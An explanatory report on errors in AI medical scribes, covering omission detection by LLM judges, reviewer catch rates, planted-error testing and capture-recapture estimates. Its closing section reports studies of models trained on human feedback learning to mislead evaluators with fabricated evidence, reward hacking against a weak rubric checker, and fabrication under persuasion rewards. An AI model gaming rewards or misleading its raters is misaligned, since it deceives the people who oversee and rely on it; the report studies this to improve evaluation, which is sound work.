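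Standard quality scores differed detectably in only two of 70 comparisons between summaries of altered and unaltered records, and both differences were small. A hospital that monitored only the average quality of its summaries would probably not notice unsupported diagnoses spreading.

AI summaries in a record slightly lowered the rated accuracy of the next summary, even when nobody had added an error on purpose. When AI summaries of earlier notes made up half of a record, an AI judge rated the next summary's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when the extra text was copied from human notes. Rewording the human notes with AI made almost no difference, so the cause was probably the content of the AI summaries rather than their wording.

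Liu and colleagues inserted the errors themselves and followed them through only one round of summarising. Real records go through many rounds, and each is another chance for an error to spread or for a clinician to notice it.

Repetition could greatly change the worked example. Suppose each patient has eight later summaries, and a quarter of them repeat each type B error that gets past review. Each error would then appear in two more documents on average. If every copy did as much harm as the original, type B's expected harm would rise from 21 to 63, while type A's would stay at 5 if no summaries repeated type A errors. Equal harm is a strong assumption, because a later copy might do less harm if it appears after the decision it could have affected, or more if a doctor who sees the same diagnosis in three notes takes it as confirmed.

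Omissions spread differently, because there is no wrong text to copy. If no note mentions the ibuprofen, no later summary of the notes can include it, but the patient may bring it up at his next visit. A false allergy is less likely to be corrected, since doctors will avoid the drug and may never find out that the patient can take it. A wrong date for a follow-up appointment could be just as serious on the day the doctor signs the note, but it stops mattering once the patient has been seen.

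## Can a second AI model catch what the reviewer misses?

A scribe company or hospital can have a second AI model, which developers call an LLM judge, check every draft note. The judge receives the transcript, the draft and an instruction, such as to decide whether the note contains an error that a clinician should know about. It returns a pass-or-fail verdict or a score, often from 0 to 10, and the software flags notes that fail or score too low.

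A judge's detection rate (the share of faulty notes it flags) means little without its false-alarm rate (the share of error-free notes it flags). A judge that flags every note has a perfect detection rate, but it saves the doctor no work because every note still needs review.

### A test with known omissions

To test judges on omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes that were known to be missing a particular fact. Clinicians' own notes leave out too much to serve as the correct versions, so AI models listed the facts in each transcript and repaired the note to include the important ones. The team then made flawed copies, each with one known error. The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, and the main results cover 495. Of those, 293 have a flawed note that lacks a fact, 95 have one with an added fact, and 107 have one with an altered fact.

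The team built eight judges by combining three choices: whether the judge checks only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gives a yes/no verdict or a score, and whether its result comes from one run or the average of eight. All eight used the same OpenAI GPT model. A judge ranked a pair correctly if it rated the flawed note lower than the correct one. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50%.

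| Judge | Added or altered text: pairs ranked correctly | Omissions: pairs ranked correctly | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, yes/no, once | 88% | 50% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy, yes/no, eight times | 90% | 51% | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Accuracy, score, once | 91% | 55% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy, score, eight times | 94% | 58% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
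| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 79% | 54% | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, eight times | 87% | 59% | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 90% | 59% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 94% | 63% | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The judges ranked 79% to 94% of the pairs correctly when the error was written in the note, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Even the 63% depends partly on ties. That judge ranked 43% of the omission pairs correctly, gave both notes the same score in 41%, and ranked the other 16% in the wrong order.

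The last two columns are closer to practice, where there is no correct version to compare the draft with. Two judges flagged about 40% of the notes that had an omission, but they also flagged nearly a third of the correct notes. The other six flagged few notes of either kind.

Physicians' labels support the results for wrong text. MEDEC is a set of short clinical texts, each with either no error or one wrong statement labelled by a physician. The last judge in the table flagged 51% of a sample of the faulty texts at a false-alarm rate of 10%, even though it had no transcripts to check them against. A different AI checker, cited in Fox and colleagues' census, had access to patients' records and agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of the statements in hospital summaries. MEDEC contains no omissions, so a judge that does well on it may still miss most omissions.

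### Why "is anything missing?" is a hard question for a model

A judge model can check "115/85" in the note about the man with swollen ankles by looking for the blood pressure in the transcript. But if it is asked whether anything is missing, nothing in the note points it to the omitted ibuprofen.

Language models also have trouble noticing omissions outside medicine. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a poem, a number sequence or a set of code changes, and a copy missing about a tenth of the lines, then asked them to list the missing lines. The best average score was 71%, on a measure that penalises both overlooked lines and wrong answers. When the task was to find inserted lines from Harry Potter instead, the three models tested scored about 99% on the poems and at least 86% on the code.

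Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each word to the other words in its input. A deleted line leaves nothing for the model to attend to. When the researchers put a marker wherever they had removed a line, scores rose by an average of 35.7%. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed where lines were missing. Nobody could add such markers to a clinical note without already knowing what it lacked.

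The models in AbsenceBench are from 2025 or earlier, but newer work has found a similar gap. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to review answer keys with planted errors, and the models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. Time to reason can help with a related task, listing every correct answer. It almost closed the gap between how well GPT-5.1 judged single answers and how well it listed them all, but only where a simple rule, such as "words with a double letter", decided which answers belonged, and no such rule decides what belongs in a clinical note.

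### Better instructions mostly change how much the judge flags

In the table of eight judges, when the verdict was yes/no, asking about completeness as well as accuracy raised detection of omissions from about 10% to about 40%, but also raised false alarms from about 8% to 32%. Asking for a score instead lowered both rates. Asking eight times made only a small difference.

On MEDEC, where no text has an omission, adding an instruction to check completeness raised the share of faulty texts the judge flagged from 87.8% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of error-free texts it flagged from 52.8% to 72.9%. The instruction did not make the judge better at distinguishing faulty texts from error-free ones.

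Asking the judge to report omissions did help. The team's company uses a judge whose prompt states that omissions are not errors. Deleting that statement slightly lowered the share of omissions detected, from 16.4% to 13.1%. When the team also added an instruction to report clinically significant omissions, detection rose, but only to 25.6%, and the share of correct notes wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1%.

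The team also tried GEPA, a program that uses an AI model to study a judge's mistakes, rewrite the judge's prompt and keep the new version if it scores better. The best rewrite for the strongest of the eight judges did well enough on 20 consultations for the team to accept it, but it improved the ranking of omission pairs by only 0.4 percentage points on 47 new consultations.

A prompt from an earlier GEPA run also seemed to fail. It told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, but during the search the judge had to answer without reasoning first, so it could not write the list. When Fox and colleagues later let the judge reason before answering, the same prompt became one of their two best methods.

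### Checking one fact at a time

Their other method is a pipeline that divides the work into separate steps:

1. A model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest with the severity rubric.
3. A judge looks for each fact in the note and answers whether it is there fully, partly or not at all.
4. A model takes a second look at any fact the judge could not find.
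5. The software flags the note if a critical fact is missing.

For the invented telephone consultation, the results might look like this:

| Fact in the transcript | Grade | In the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ankles swollen since the amlodipine increase | Critical | Yes |
| Not breathless | Critical | Yes |
| Home blood pressure 150/85 | Critical | No |
| Takes ibuprofen most days | Critical | No |
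| The ibuprofen is for a sore knee | Peripheral | No |
| Amlodipine reduced to 5 mg | Critical | Yes |
| Patient to ring again in two weeks | Supporting | Yes |

The judge now has to check whether the note records that he takes ibuprofen most days, which it can do by searching the note. The software would flag this draft and list the ibuprofen and the blood pressure.

The pipeline would not report the invented advice about chest pain or the invented examination, because neither corresponds to a fact on the list. When the team scored notes by how many of the listed facts each contained, the scores ranked only 66% of the pairs with added or altered text correctly, fewer than any of the eight judges did. A hospital that used the pipeline would therefore also need an ordinary judge.

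The rule in step 5 also improves detection. The pipeline checks about 38 facts per consultation, so one missing fact barely changes the total. Correct notes contained 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. On 47 consultations kept out of the prompt searches, flagging any note missing a critical fact detected 20.6% of the omissions. A cut-off based on the total detected only 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

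Most of the improvement comes from answering separately for each fact. On those 47 consultations, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly, and 63% when its prompt included a list of facts. A simpler version of the pipeline that still answered separately for each fact reached 79%.

Across the main benchmark, the two methods performed as follows. The figures for the single prompt are a majority vote over three runs.

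| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Correct notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation from the transcript | A score below 10 |

Suppose 150 of 1,000 draft notes have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would flag 37 of those 150, along with 23 correct notes. The single prompt would flag 55 of them, along with 53 correct notes. Both methods would miss most of the omissions. With the single prompt, the doctor would also have to reread each flagged note against its transcript to find out what, if anything, was missing.

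### When the fact appears somewhere else in the note

Neither method could detect an omission when the note repeated the fact elsewhere. In 57 pairs, the team deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged four (7%), about as often as it flagged correct notes.

A judge that searches the whole note for a fact will find the remaining statement of it, which was under a different heading in about 90% of such pairs. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not tested this.

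### How much to trust the benchmark

AI models built most of the benchmark, using a method much like the pipeline's. The same model lists the facts for both. If it tends to miss some kind of fact, that fact will be absent from both lists, and the pipeline's score will not drop for missing it. This is less worrying because a cruder fact-checking method, with its own prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked omission pairs about as well as the pipeline did.

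A physician also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. But the physician is a co-author of the paper, and the team sells evaluation tools. The same physician graded ten flagged omissions and at first considered only one critical. After seeing the model's reasons, the physician accepted six as critical and thought all ten mattered clinically.

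Both methods flagged far more notes when the team tried them on drafts from the three commercial scribes in the census. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of those in which the census had found no error. For the single prompt, the figures were 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions, because the census applied a strict standard. With a lower cut-off, the single prompt's figures were 32.2% and 5.2%, but the team chose that cut-off using the same notes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

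The choice of model matters too. The team reran one of the ordinary judges, which scores accuracy and completeness once, on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It detected 19.9% of the omissions with 2.1% false alarms, while the same judge on the GPT model detected 4.7% with 5.7% false alarms. When the team counted any score below 10 as a flag, the Gemini judge detected 44.9% of the omissions, more than either fact-by-fact method in the main test, but it also had more false alarms, at 9.6%.

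An ordinary judge on a better model may therefore be more useful than the main results suggest. Gemini could not run with reasoning switched off, so the gain may have come from the reasoning, the model or both. Gemini still ranked fewer pairs correctly for omissions (68%) than for wrong text (96%). Checking facts separately with Gemini also still detected slightly more omissions than the ordinary judge did at the same false-alarm rate (22.1% compared with 16.5%).

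### What other researchers have found

*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on chatbot answers to patients' medical questions. Given one complete and one incomplete answer, the judges would score the complete one better 49% to 66% of the time, where 50% is chance. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. Giving the judges examples and more detailed scoring rules made them flag more answers but did not help them tell complete answers from incomplete ones. These results closely match the benchmark's, although a judge needs medical knowledge to see what a chatbot's answer lacks, whereas the information a scribe omits is in the transcript.

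Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study of mental health chatbots by Hussain and colleagues that found the opposite pattern, but the measure used in that study depends on how common each kind of error is.

Bedi and colleagues detected far more omissions, but with many more flags. Their software, CARE, rates how important each sentence in the source is and whether the summary covers it, then highlights important sentences that seem to be missing. On consultation transcripts, it highlighted 29% of the text, which included 89% of the omissions. On long hospital records, it highlighted more than 60% of the sentences. Another AI model, GPT-5, decided which sentences counted as omissions.

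### Do people and models miss different errors?

A second checker is most useful if it catches errors that physicians miss. The judges missed omissions more often than wrong text, but the patient-message study was too small to show whether physicians do too.

DeLucia and colleagues compared the reasons AI judges and clinicians gave when both considered an answer incomplete. The judges and clinicians named the same omission in only about a quarter of cases and entirely different ones in 30%. The clinicians' choices served as the standard, so some of the omissions the judges named may have been trivial.

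Bedi and colleagues measured the overlap in a small trial. Three clinicians reviewed 75 summaries, some with CARE's highlights and some without, and marked important sentences that the summary had left out. With the highlights on screen, 79.0% of the omissions were either marked by a clinician or highlighted by CARE:

| Who found the omission | Share of omissions |
| --- | --- |
| Clinician and CARE | 38.0% |
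| Clinician only | 22.3% |
| CARE only | 18.7% |
| Neither | 21.0% |

CARE highlighted just under half of the omissions that the clinicians missed, but there is no sign that it was especially good at finding them. Together, CARE and the clinicians found slightly less than the 83% or so of omissions they would have found if each had missed omissions independently of the other. The clinicians could see the highlights, which may have increased the overlap between what they found and what CARE found.

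### Do highlights and links help reviewers?

The 79.0% includes every omission that CARE highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. Clinicians themselves marked 60.3% of the omissions when they saw the highlights, up from 50.4% without them, but the difference could have been due to chance. As measured by GPT-5, editing reduced the summaries' omission rate by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinician had seen the highlights.

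The results for invented text are just as uncertain. Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of the unsupported sentences with CARE's flags and 47% without them. But they edited the flagged sentences no more often than those CARE had missed, so the flags may not have caused the improvement. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way, much longer than most doctors can spend on a note.

Other software links each phrase in a summary to its source passage. One example in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) is the Traceable Texts interface. Such links could save reviewers from searching a long source. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts checked a sample of the passages that crowd workers had marked as errors in AI summaries, and slightly over half were not errors. The researchers suspected that workers had marked passages as wrong when they could not quickly find them in the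 source.

People seem to like having source passages when they check AI answers. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a study in which eight people checked answers with and without passages from the source document. Without a useful passage, they often searched for keywords instead, and one said that highlighting sentences within a long passage "helps a lot". The study assessed whether the passages were useful but did not measure how many errors people caught.

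Links to the transcript should help most when text in the note is wrong. If the doctor clicks on "115/85" and sees "150 over 85" in the transcript, she can correct it at once. But she can't click on the missing ibuprofen. To expose that omission, the software would have to highlight the parts of the transcript that the note left out, as CARE does. Much of that text is small talk or detail that doesn't belong in the note, and in the trial fewer than one in five of the sentences CARE highlighted were real omissions.

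## How should an evaluation measure output that is plausible but wrong?

Figures are still missing for the share of AI scribes' errors that reviewers catch, but researchers could measure it with methods that proofreaders, software inspectors and airports already use. The same methods suit other AI output that reads well but may be wrong, such as a legal summary or a computer program.

### Take the truth from the source

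Developers often evaluate an AI's note by how well it matches a reference note, which a clinician wrote about the same consultation. Two public collections supply such reference notes, PriMock57 for British consultations and ACI-Bench for American ones. Fox and colleagues checked 98 of these notes against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 in the British notes and 7.1 in the American ones. In one consultation the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note recorded the contusion as a definite diagnosis.

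The exact averages depend on the review standard, but an answer key with close to that many errors will distort the scores. If the clinician's note about the man with swollen ankles leaves out the ibuprofen, a scribe that also leaves it out gets full marks, while one that records it may lose marks for adding something.

A better answer key is a list of facts taken from the transcript before anyone looks at the AI's note. Fox and colleagues tested their benchmark's lists on consultations the team had written, and the lists included 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had written down. But 17 of the 98 reference notes the team repaired with the lists still failed the team's strictest check.

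Transcripts can be wrong too, so the recording is a safer source for a figure such as a blood pressure of 150/85. Neither shows what the doctor saw during an examination. To check those findings, researchers need a simulated visit with a script that sets them in advance.

### Plant errors in matched versions of a note

Researchers can start with a correct note and make several copies, each with one error. One copy omits the ibuprofen, another adds advice about chest pain, another records an examination that never happened, and another changes a value from 150 to 115. Each reviewer sees only one version, because anyone who has read two could spot the difference.

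Errors of different types also have to match in severity and plausibility. If the omissions are trivial and the wrong doses are lethal, researchers can't separate the effect of severity from the effect of error type. Clinicians who are not among the reviewers can grade the severity of each error with a written rubric and rate how natural the faulty note reads. Real errors from earlier audits are a good model for the planted ones.

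Airport security researchers use a similar design. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 professional screeners on X-ray images of 600 bags or trays. Each image had two versions, one with a weapon or other threat and one without, and each screener saw at most one of them.

The correct versions let researchers count false corrections, where a reviewer changes something that was right. A reviewer who rewrites every sentence would remove every planted error but might damage the note. Researchers should report false corrections per correct note, because their share of all edits can rise even when their number falls. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in scientific papers. On clean copies of machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt reduced one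 model's false flags from 12 to 9, but it also reduced total flags from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

An evaluation should record whether reviewers notice an error separately from whether they correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, but revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Some may not have revised their rating because it was already correct.

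In a study of notes, the signed text would show which errors the doctor corrected. Researchers could then point out each remaining error and ask whether the doctor had noticed it but thought it unimportant. Software could also record how long each section was on screen, which would help distinguish errors the doctor read without noticing from errors in passages the doctor skipped.

The study should publish its review standard beside its catch rates, since changing only the AI reviewers' instruction greatly changed the error count in the scribe census. Fox and colleagues released every prompt, AI model version and verdict from that census, so another team can repeat the count. None of the three scribe products showed a version number, so the researchers could only report the dates of the notes.

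### How many readings does a comparison need?

Suppose reviewers really catch 30% of omissions and 50% of wrong numbers. A standard formula gives the number of readings a study needs to detect the difference, where a reading is one reviewer checking one planted error:

**Readings of each type = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that does not exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the real difference, known as its power. The result is 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.25) ÷ 0.04, or about 90 readings of each type. With 20 readings of each, the number per error in the patient-message study, the chance of detecting the difference would be only about one in four. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 30% versus 40%, takes about 350 readings of each type.

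The formula assumes readings are independent, but a careful doctor may catch most errors in a batch and a tired one may miss most. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the number of readings by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of readings each reviewer contributes and ρ measures how alike one reviewer's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). This table uses an invented ρ of 0.1 and assumes a different group of reviewers reads each type.

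| Readings per reviewer | Readings needed of each type | Reviewers needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 | 126 | 26 |
| 10 | 171 | 18 |
| 30 | 351 | 12 |

If the same reviewers read both types of error, a careful doctor raises both catch rates. Some of the variation between reviewers cancels out when the rates are compared, so the study can be smaller. The study also needs many different examples of each type, because if 90 doctors all read the same wrong dose, it measures only how hard that one dose is to catch.

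An evaluation in which errors are as rare as they are in practice takes many hours of clinicians' time. Reviewers may miss more errors when errors are rare, and the physicians at Davis considered an error potentially serious in only about 5% of drafts. A study of four error types with 90 readings each needs 360 planted errors. If only 5% of the notes contain one, reviewers have to read 7,200 notes, which takes 540 hours at 4.5 minutes a note.

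Researchers could lower the study's cost by running the main comparison with more frequent errors and testing the effect of rarity separately on a few of those errors. They could also plant errors in notes that doctors have to read anyway.

### Planted errors in live use

Airports have tested screeners during ordinary work for years. Threat image projection software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was an added picture. If it was, the screener checks the bag again with the picture removed.

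Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the projected threats also did better in the covert tests. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch may therefore overstate the share of real errors they catch, even when it correctly separates good reviewers from poor ones.

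The airport needed about 100 projected images per screener before it could compare individual screeners with the minimum acceptable reliability. Four years later it needed 189, probably because most screeners were by then finding nearly all the images, so their scores differed little.

These figures suggest that hospitals should use planted errors to compare types of error, not to grade doctors. If software planted one error in every 50 notes, a doctor with 20 patients a day would take 250 working days to reach 100 planted errors. A hospital with 100 such doctors would collect the 360 readings needed to compare four error types in nine days.

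Police departments can already plant errors in AI drafts. Axon's Draft One writes police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes an optional setting that inserts "obvious errors" into the draft. In one example, an international spy network turns out to be a group of highly trained squirrels. The officer can't copy the text or submit the report until the errors are gone.

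Westword's *RoboCop on Patrol* reports that police in Frederick and Wheat Ridge, Colorado, use the option, while Arvada and Westminster have switched it off. In a staged demonstration in Arvada, the software made two errors of its own, changing the name Martines to "Martinez" and a vape pen to a "bank pen". The officer caught both errors.

Planted errors about squirrels test only whether the officer read the passage containing them. An officer who deletes them may still overlook a plausible but wrong name, such as "Martinez", or may skim the draft for something silly and ignore the rest. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, refuse AI-written police narratives partly because they expect officers to miss small errors. The setting that plants the errors also doesn't measure how often officers catch them, because every submitted report has had them removed. A department would have to count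 the officers who first tried to submit a report with the squirrels still in it.

A second Axon setting requires officers to change a minimum share of the words, which each department sets between 10% and 40%. Deleting the planted errors doesn't count, but moving words around does, so an officer can meet the requirement without correcting anything.

Auditors need the original draft as well as the final report to measure how officers handle the software's natural errors. The digital rights group EFF (2025) found that Axon's Draft One kept no drafts, and that on at least three occasions a bug had let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting unread reports. Axon has since added an option to keep the original draft, but it is off by default.

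### Risks to patients and predictable errors

An error planted in a real medical note could stay there. To prevent this, software could keep the correct text and restore it when the doctor signs, whether or not she caught the error. But she might act on a wrong dose before signing, or rewrite the sentence around it so that the software could not restore the original cleanly. A planted omission is even riskier if the software fails to put the missing fact back.

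A hospital could start with simulated or past consultations, then move to live notes, excluding urgent cases and drug doses. But if it excludes doses, it would not learn how often its doctors catch wrong doses in ordinary work.

Reviewers might also learn to recognise planted errors. Airport screeners have reported spotting some projected threats because the images looked artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues found a visible flaw in about one in six images, and threats that lay at an odd angle to the other items were easier to detect. But the effect was small. They estimated that without the badly aligned images, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of projected threats instead of 11.7%.

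Repetition may be a bigger problem. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, and detection still rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. They advise airports to replace the images that nearly everyone finds. A hospital could likewise replace easily caught errors with new ones from its own audits.

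Finding a planted error could also make a doctor less careful with the rest of the note. Buser and colleagues describe a similar risk at airports, where a screener may assume a bag is safe once the system shows it contains no projected threat. But doctors who know that some notes contain planted errors may read every note more carefully. The measured catch rate would then overstate how many errors doctors catch at hospitals that don't plant them, though patients at the hospital that does would benefit.

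### Estimating the errors that nobody found

A hospital that does not want to plant errors can estimate how many natural ones its auditors missed by using capture–recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) recounts how the mathematician George Pólya applied the idea to proofreading in 1975.

Suppose two doctors separately check the same batch of notes against the recordings. One finds 30 errors and the other finds 24, including 18 that the first also found. The second doctor therefore found 18 of the first doctor's 30, or 60%. If she found 60% of all the errors, her 24 imply a total of 40. Together the doctors found 36, so about four remain. In general, where the reviewers find a and b errors and c of them are the same:

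**Estimated total = a × b ÷ c**

**Estimated number that both missed = (a − c) × (b − c) ÷ c**

Weisstein, in *Proofreading Mistakes*, derives both by assuming that a reviewer who finds a given fraction of the errors the other reviewer found also finds that fraction of all errors. That assumption fails when some errors are harder to find than others. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that a model with one fixed chance of detection can then give extremely misleading results.

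Imagine 100 obvious errors, of which each reviewer finds 90%, and 100 plausible ones, of which each finds 20%:

| | Obvious | Plausible | All together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual errors | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by each reviewer | 90 | 20 | 110 |
| Found by both | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 | 142 |

When the two kinds of error are combined, the formula estimates that both reviewers missed about seven errors, but they actually missed 65. The estimate is too low because both reviewers find most of the obvious errors, which makes their search look more thorough than it was. Estimating each kind separately gives correct results here, but only because all the errors within a kind are equally hard to find. In practice, the estimate for plausible errors would also be unstable, since it depends on just four errors that both reviewers found.

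The trial of the CARE software by Bedi and colleagues allows a rough check of the formula against real data. Based on the overlap between the omissions the clinicians found and those CARE found, the formula gives 11% as the share of the actual total that both missed, but the trial's own count was 21%. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians could see CARE's highlights.

Software engineers have had similar trouble estimating the defects left after an inspection. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. The formula can also give too high an estimate if one doctor concentrates on drugs and the other on the history, because they will find few of the same errors. For plausible errors, though, the figure from two reviewers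 with the same habits is better treated as a minimum.

### When human approval is the measure

Developers often test an AI model by asking people whether its answers are correct, or which of two answers they prefer. If people approve every correct answer, the result is:

**Approval rate = share correct + (share wrong × share of wrong answers that people miss)**

Approval rates can favor the less accurate of two models if its errors are more plausible. Suppose users approve every answer in which they notice no error. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly, and whose users miss 20% of its errors, would have an approval rate of 84%. A model that answers only 70% correctly, but whose users miss 60% of its errors, would have an approval rate of 88%. A hospital that judged scribes by how many notes doctors signed without edits could likewise rank a less accurate scribe higher.

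Training can make the problem worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the original model to earn higher predicted ratings. If raters tend to miss certain errors, the original model may learn to make them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with small models of the time. In one, a model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted wrong answers.

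| Task | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' answers, so laziness does not explain the higher approval. The trained model's fabricated evidence was more convincing, and its answers contained fewer contradictions. Its faulty programs often passed the students' few simple tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model's answers misled people far less often.

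A later examination of the code casts doubt on how much this reveals about ordinary training. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) found that the software had cut the passages so short that they lacked the information needed to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. As a result, the model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models never saw the passages, so they could judge only how good an argument sounded.

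Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. The newer model learned little from the shortened passages, but even with those it did not trade accuracy for reward. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human evaluations or the other two experiments, and they accept that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

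The original figures are therefore still evidence that people can find one set of wrong answers more convincing than another, but they are weak evidence that standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They also illustrate what happens when a checker lacks the source, because the reward model scored arguments without seeing the passage, much as a doctor may have to judge a note without the recording.

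Newer experiments have found related problems with other kinds of reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a weak AI checker scored a model's answers, including answers to medical questions, against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models then reviewed the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met. In the medical experiments, the panel rejected about 39% of these judgments near the start of training and about 64% by the end. The checker and the panel were both AI, so the result does not show what human raters would have missed.

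*Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that training on human feedback can make models indifferent to the truth, which leads to flattery, vague wording and unverified claims. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded models only for how far they changed someone's beliefs, and the models used unacceptable tactics, including fabrication, much more often. Combining instructions about which tactics to use, a better starting model and a reward that accounted for tactics made the models more honest and more persuasive.

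A scribe vendor that trained its model on doctors' edits would need a similar safeguard. An omission the doctor missed would leave no edit, so it would count as a success in training. The vendor could check a sample of notes against the recordings to find out whether fewer edits meant fewer errors.
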